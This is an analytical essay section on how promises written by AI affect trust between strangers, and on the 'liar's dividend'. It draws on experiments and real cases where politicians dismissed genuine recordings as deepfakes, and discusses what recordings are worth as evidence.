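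### Cheaper promises in a game of trust

A reader who trusts a stranger's intentions takes a different kind of risk. Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, had 541 pairs of strangers play a game online for small sums. Player A could end the game at once, which gave each player £1.25, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either keep £3.50 and leave A with nothing, or take £2.50 and roll a die that gave A a five-in-six chance of £3.

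Some pairs couldn't communicate. In others, B could first write A a message. In a third group, B could either write a message or choose one of five promises that ChatGPT had written, and A knew that B had this option.

| | No messages | B could write | B could write or choose an AI promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| B promised to roll | – | 56% | 82% |
| A trusted B after a promise | – | 62% | 57% |
| A trusted B, all pairs | 42% | 56% | 51% |
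| B rolled, all pairs | 46% | 66% | 76% |

With AI available, more people made promises, and their partners believed the promises somewhat less. These two changes roughly canceled out. The difference in overall trust between the groups with messages (56% and 51%) could easily be due to chance, as could the fall from 62% to 57%. The experiment shows no sign of a collapse in trust, but it is too small to rule out a moderate decline.

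Any extra doubt was a mistake, because people kept their promises about as often with AI available (78% of the time) as without it (79%). When AI was available, a player who trusted B could expect about £1.90, so one who refused gave up about 65p on average.

The AI option may also have hurt people who didn't use it. When B could have chosen a ready-made promise but sent nothing, A trusted him in only 9 of 32 cases, though 21 of those 32 silent players rolled. A player who can promise with one click and doesn't may look as if he is planning to cheat. When B wrote his own promise, A trusted him 58% of the time, slightly less than in the group without AI, but only 19 people wrote their own. Honest people who are slow to speak may be trusted less when speaking becomes easy, though these samples are too small to prove it.

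Like many forum users, the players were strangers who exchanged a single message that nobody could verify. But a real person chose each AI promise, and most of those people kept it, whereas a hidden persuader's story commits nobody to anything. If more than about 36% of the promises had come from operators who never rolled, and everyone else had kept theirs 78% of the time, A would have earned more by refusing to trust any of them.

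## Whether general distrust helps liars deny true reports

When readers doubt a true report, the person it accuses benefits. Suppose someone leaks a memo showing that the battery plant's owner knew the fumes were harmful. The owner benefits if the neighbors think somebody may have forged the memo, even if he never persuades them that the air is clean.

### How the excuse works

Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named this gain the liar's dividend. They were writing about deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Although most of the harms they list arise because somebody believes a fake, the liar's dividend arises because people know that fakes exist, which lets a person caught on a genuine recording call it a deepfake. Chesney and Citron concluded that the dividend grows as the public learns more about the danger, so well-meant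 warnings can help liars.

Their argument has three steps. People learn that fakes are common, so they give genuine evidence less weight, and a denial then sounds more plausible. The memo can put numbers on this. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the owner did or didn't write such a memo. If he did, there is a 20% chance that an employee leaks it. Whether or not he did, there is a chance f that somebody posts a forgery. The likelihood ratio of a memo that turns up on the forum is then

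(0.2 + 0.8f) / f.

| Chance of a forgery (f) | Likelihood ratio of the memo | Reader's confidence that the owner wrote one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8 | 95% |
| 5% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 55% |

A reader who acts only when she is 70% sure will stop acting on the memo once f passes about 13%.

In this example the owner's denial shouldn't matter. An innocent owner would deny the memo too, so a reader who has already allowed for forgeries learns nothing from the denial. But if he talks about how easy forgery has become, she may raise her estimate of f. If it rises from 5% to 20%, her confidence falls from 83% to 64%, which is low enough to keep him safe.

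Distrust adds to a liar's gain only when it exceeds what the facts justify, so critics of blanket skepticism aren't quite fair when they blame distrust for the whole liar's dividend, as they tend to do. If f really is 20%, the reader is right to be only 64% sure a memo is genuine, and the owner escapes because of the forgers. Her caution also protects innocent people, since about 36 of every 100 memos in circulation would then accuse an owner who never wrote one. A blanket skeptic stays at 50% even when f is 1%, so the owner doesn't need to deny anything.

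A denial can also work for reasons that have little to do with general skepticism. If the owner says that his enemies forged the memo, people who already like him get a reason to keep supporting him, whether they believe him or only want something to say in his defense. This would work just as well if nobody in the town had heard of deepfakes.

### Five experiments with real scandals

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested both routes in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a real report of an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, all out of office. Some participants then saw a response that the researchers had written.

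In one response, the politician exploited uncertainty by calling the story false and misleading and saying that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there" (*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, 2024). In another, the politician blamed opponents and appealed to supporters. Participants then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows the change in support in standard deviations.

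| Evidence, and the alternative to denial | Denial that played on uncertainty | Denial that blamed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, compared with silence (four experiments combined) | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Text, compared with an apology | +0.10 | Not tested |
| Video, compared with silence (February 2021) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video, compared with silence (November 2022) | Not significant | +0.14 |

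These effects are small to medium by the usual standards of political psychology, but they came from a single short statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read only the report said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a denial. In the fourth experiment, that share fell from 58% to about 49%.

The researchers expected the appeal to uncertainty to work best on independents, who have no party loyalty to guide them, but it didn't. They also expected the attack on opponents to work best within the politician's own party. It raised support more there (0.28) than in the opposing party (0.17), but the difference was no longer significant when they counted only attentive participants. Even people from the opposing party typically moved from strongly disagreeing to disagreeing that they would support the politician.

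This makes it hard to distinguish the two routes. In the fifth experiment, where the researchers asked most directly whether the politician had really made the remark, 44% of people who saw no response believed it. Belief fell to 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents, so both kinds of denial made people doubt that the remark was real. The earlier experiments used a vaguer question, and belief did not change significantly in those that compared a denial with silence. Schiff and colleagues therefore leave open whether some participants gave the politician credit for other reasons, such as a willingness to challenge the press.

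Denials didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence, although only 23–33% of people who saw no response trusted the media. Trust was lower after a denial than after an apology, but that may be because a politician who apologizes confirms that the press was right.

None of this directly tests whether general distrust helps liars. The researchers randomly assigned the denial, not how skeptical people were when they read it. To test this, they would have had to make some participants more suspicious of everything, then see whether the same denial worked better on them.

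One comparison in the third experiment comes fairly close to testing this, because some participants read a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation. If talk of widespread fakery gives liars a new advantage, the appeal to uncertainty should have raised support noticeably more than the flat denial did. It raised support by only 0.06 standard deviations more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liars may therefore gain about as much today as they always have. However, flat denials may also work better now that people know about fakes, and the experiment couldn't test that.

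The setting may also have made the denials more effective than they would be in practice. Participants read them immediately after the report, whereas a real politician may answer days later, after others have checked the story. When the second experiment added a fact-check rejecting the politician's denial, the gain in support disappeared. That is encouraging, but the denial had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that comparison, so the fact-check had only a small effect to remove.

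### Whether video still holds up

The study's most reassuring finding, that denials had little effect against video, may be out of date. Williamson points out in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that the experiments took place before convincing deepfakes were easy to make. The one denial that worked against video came in the later of the two video experiments, when only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first. Growing awareness is only one possible explanation, because the later experiment also drew on a different pool of participants and followed the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high.

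Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) returned to the question in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, using an experiment from early 2024. They showed a German sample of 182 people a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology.

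People who read the deepfake claim rated the politicians' leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated. Trust in the media didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but in the American experiment that included an apology, it was lower after the denial.

The result shows that people can come to doubt a genuine video, but it probably overstates what the liar gains. Apologizing for being drunk at work confirms that the politician was drunk, and the researchers then asked how well he could lead. The study had no group that read neither response, so they can't tell how much the denial raised his rating and how much the apology lowered it. They estimate that only about a sixth of the difference between the two ratings came from the belief that the video was fake. The participants, mostly students, also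 had no prior view of either politician.

Someone other than the accused can discredit a true report by calling it fake. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) describes a two-wave experiment in which participants watched an authentic political speech about the European Union's climate policy. Some also saw a bogus fact-check that called the speech either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both labels made the video seem less credible, and the effect lasted three days. It also appeared when participants saw the label three days after the video.

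Neither label changed what people thought of the policy, and they found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one. A liar may therefore do better by calling a recording misleading than by calling it computer-generated. Hameleers and Marquart's result also matters for hidden persuaders, who could post false fact-checks from accounts with no visible connection to the person they are protecting.

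### Real recordings that people called fake

Politicians dismissed real recordings as fake before AI could have faked them. Schiff and colleagues mention Jim Fouts, an American mayor who in 2017 called recordings of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real.

In September 2025, a video circulated that showed somebody throwing objects from an upper window of the White House. President Trump told reporters that AI had probably made it. The Associated Press reported that his staff had already indicated that the video was real, and a White House official had attributed the scene to a contractor doing maintenance. Trump also said that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. Because so little was at stake, the episode provides almost no evidence about whether blaming AI works, but it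 does show that a politician can see the appeal of the excuse.

An older case from Sudan gives better evidence of how the public reacts. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording in which he and two other men expressed damaging political views. The recording was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement on X and found that 91.4% distrusted the statement and 1.9% accepted it.

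Many of the people who replied had listened closely and pointed to inside jokes, local slang and voices that overlapped in ways they thought AI couldn't yet imitate. Others said that Ardol's reputation settled the matter, or that nobody would bother to fake a man of so little importance. Popular replies to a political post don't represent the public, and Mohamed acknowledges that commenters may be more partisan than people who only read. Still, the case is evidence against the idea that a liar need only mention AI to be believed. Improvements in AI audio will weaken the argument about overlapping voices but not the one about reputation.

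In another case from Sudan, disbelief did spread. Early in the civil war that began in April 2023, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that AI had produced the videos of him alive. Detection tools contradicted the claim. But in a survey that Mohamed cites, only 52.6% of the 378 people who had seen such a video thought it was real. The rest distrusted it or weren't sure.

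Many people in that story wanted Hemedti dead, and the existence of deepfakes gave them a reason to ignore evidence that he was alive. Nobody was using doubt to escape blame for a true report. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, may have faced a similar problem in March 2026. The encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend* cites a New York Times report, published during the war in Iran, that he had posted a "proof of life" video while AI was raising doubts about what was real. He was trying to establish something true, so any remaining doubt kept people from believing an honest claim and did not help a liar.

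Selective doubt explains the two Sudanese cases better than general doubt does. People rejected an excuse from a politician they disliked and accepted a weak story about an enemy's death. If that is typical, a liar's success depends more on how many people want him to be innocent than on how skeptical the public is.

### What recordings are worth

Philosophers disagree about how much people lose when fakes become common. In his 2020 paper "The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes", Don Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the information genuine videos carry, even if nobody falls for a fake. In the memo example, this loss of information is the fall in the likelihood ratio from 20.8 to 1.8.

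Regina Rini, also writing in 2020, is more concerned about what people say when they aren't being recorded. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for testimony. They settle some disputes directly, and people are more careful about what they claim when a recording might turn up. If anyone can dismiss a recording, they have less reason to be careful. On her account, the liar's dividend would grow over time, because politicians who no longer feared recordings would lie more freely about events nobody had filmed.

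In a 2023 paper, Joshua Habgood-Coote rejects talk of an "epistemic apocalypse". People have manipulated photographs for almost as long as they have taken them, and he argues that recordings were never trustworthy on their own. They were useful because social practices governed who made them, how editors treated them and what happened to people who faked them. Those practices can adapt, and he thinks predictions of collapse distract from the harm that fakes already do to people, such as women whose faces appear in pornography without their consent.

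The evidence so far partly supports Habgood-Coote. Most denials failed against video in the American experiments, and Ardol's audience judged his recording partly by what they knew about him. But Fallis and Rini can still be right even if trust in recordings doesn't collapse. If a recording that once made people 95% sure now makes them 83% sure, it is still useful, but a few politicians will escape blame because of the difference. Habgood-Coote's reply also helps anonymous witnesses least. If a recording is believable because of who made it and who checked it, one from an unknown account lacks most of that support even before anybody mentions AI.

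### From named politicians to anonymous witnesses

The American experiments used surveys to test politicians' replies to scandal reports, so applying them to leaks and eyewitness posts is an inference. It is more reasonable because Schiff and colleagues removed signs of which news organization had reported each scandal, so participants couldn't rely on a trusted outlet. The denials also worked best against text, which is what most anonymous witnesses post.

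Other differences could make the effect larger or smaller on a forum. Readers already believe an anonymous accusation less than a news story, so a denial can't lower their belief as much. But a newspaper can answer a denial by describing how it got the story, and a fact-checker can confirm the evidence. If the plant employee proves that she had access to the owner's memo, she reveals to him that she leaked it, so she can safely answer his denials only with more unverified messages.

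Defenders of blanket skepticism can say that their policy covers only unverified messages. A reader who follows it exactly would still believe a newspaper that had authenticated the memo, and would ignore the owner's denial because he has an obvious interest in making it. When the press has exposed a liar, then, the policy does harm only if distrust of unverified messages spreads to verified reports. The American experiments are somewhat reassuring because one denial didn't lower trust in the media, but they didn't test the effect of years of denials or warnings.

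The policy greatly helps liars whom only an anonymous witness can expose. Ardol's recording reached the public as a leak on social media, so a strict skeptic would have given it no weight. The people who listened recognized the voices and the jokes, and saw through his excuse. The plant employee who types out what she remembers of a meeting gives her readers no voice to recognize, so the owner's denial would be harder to overcome.
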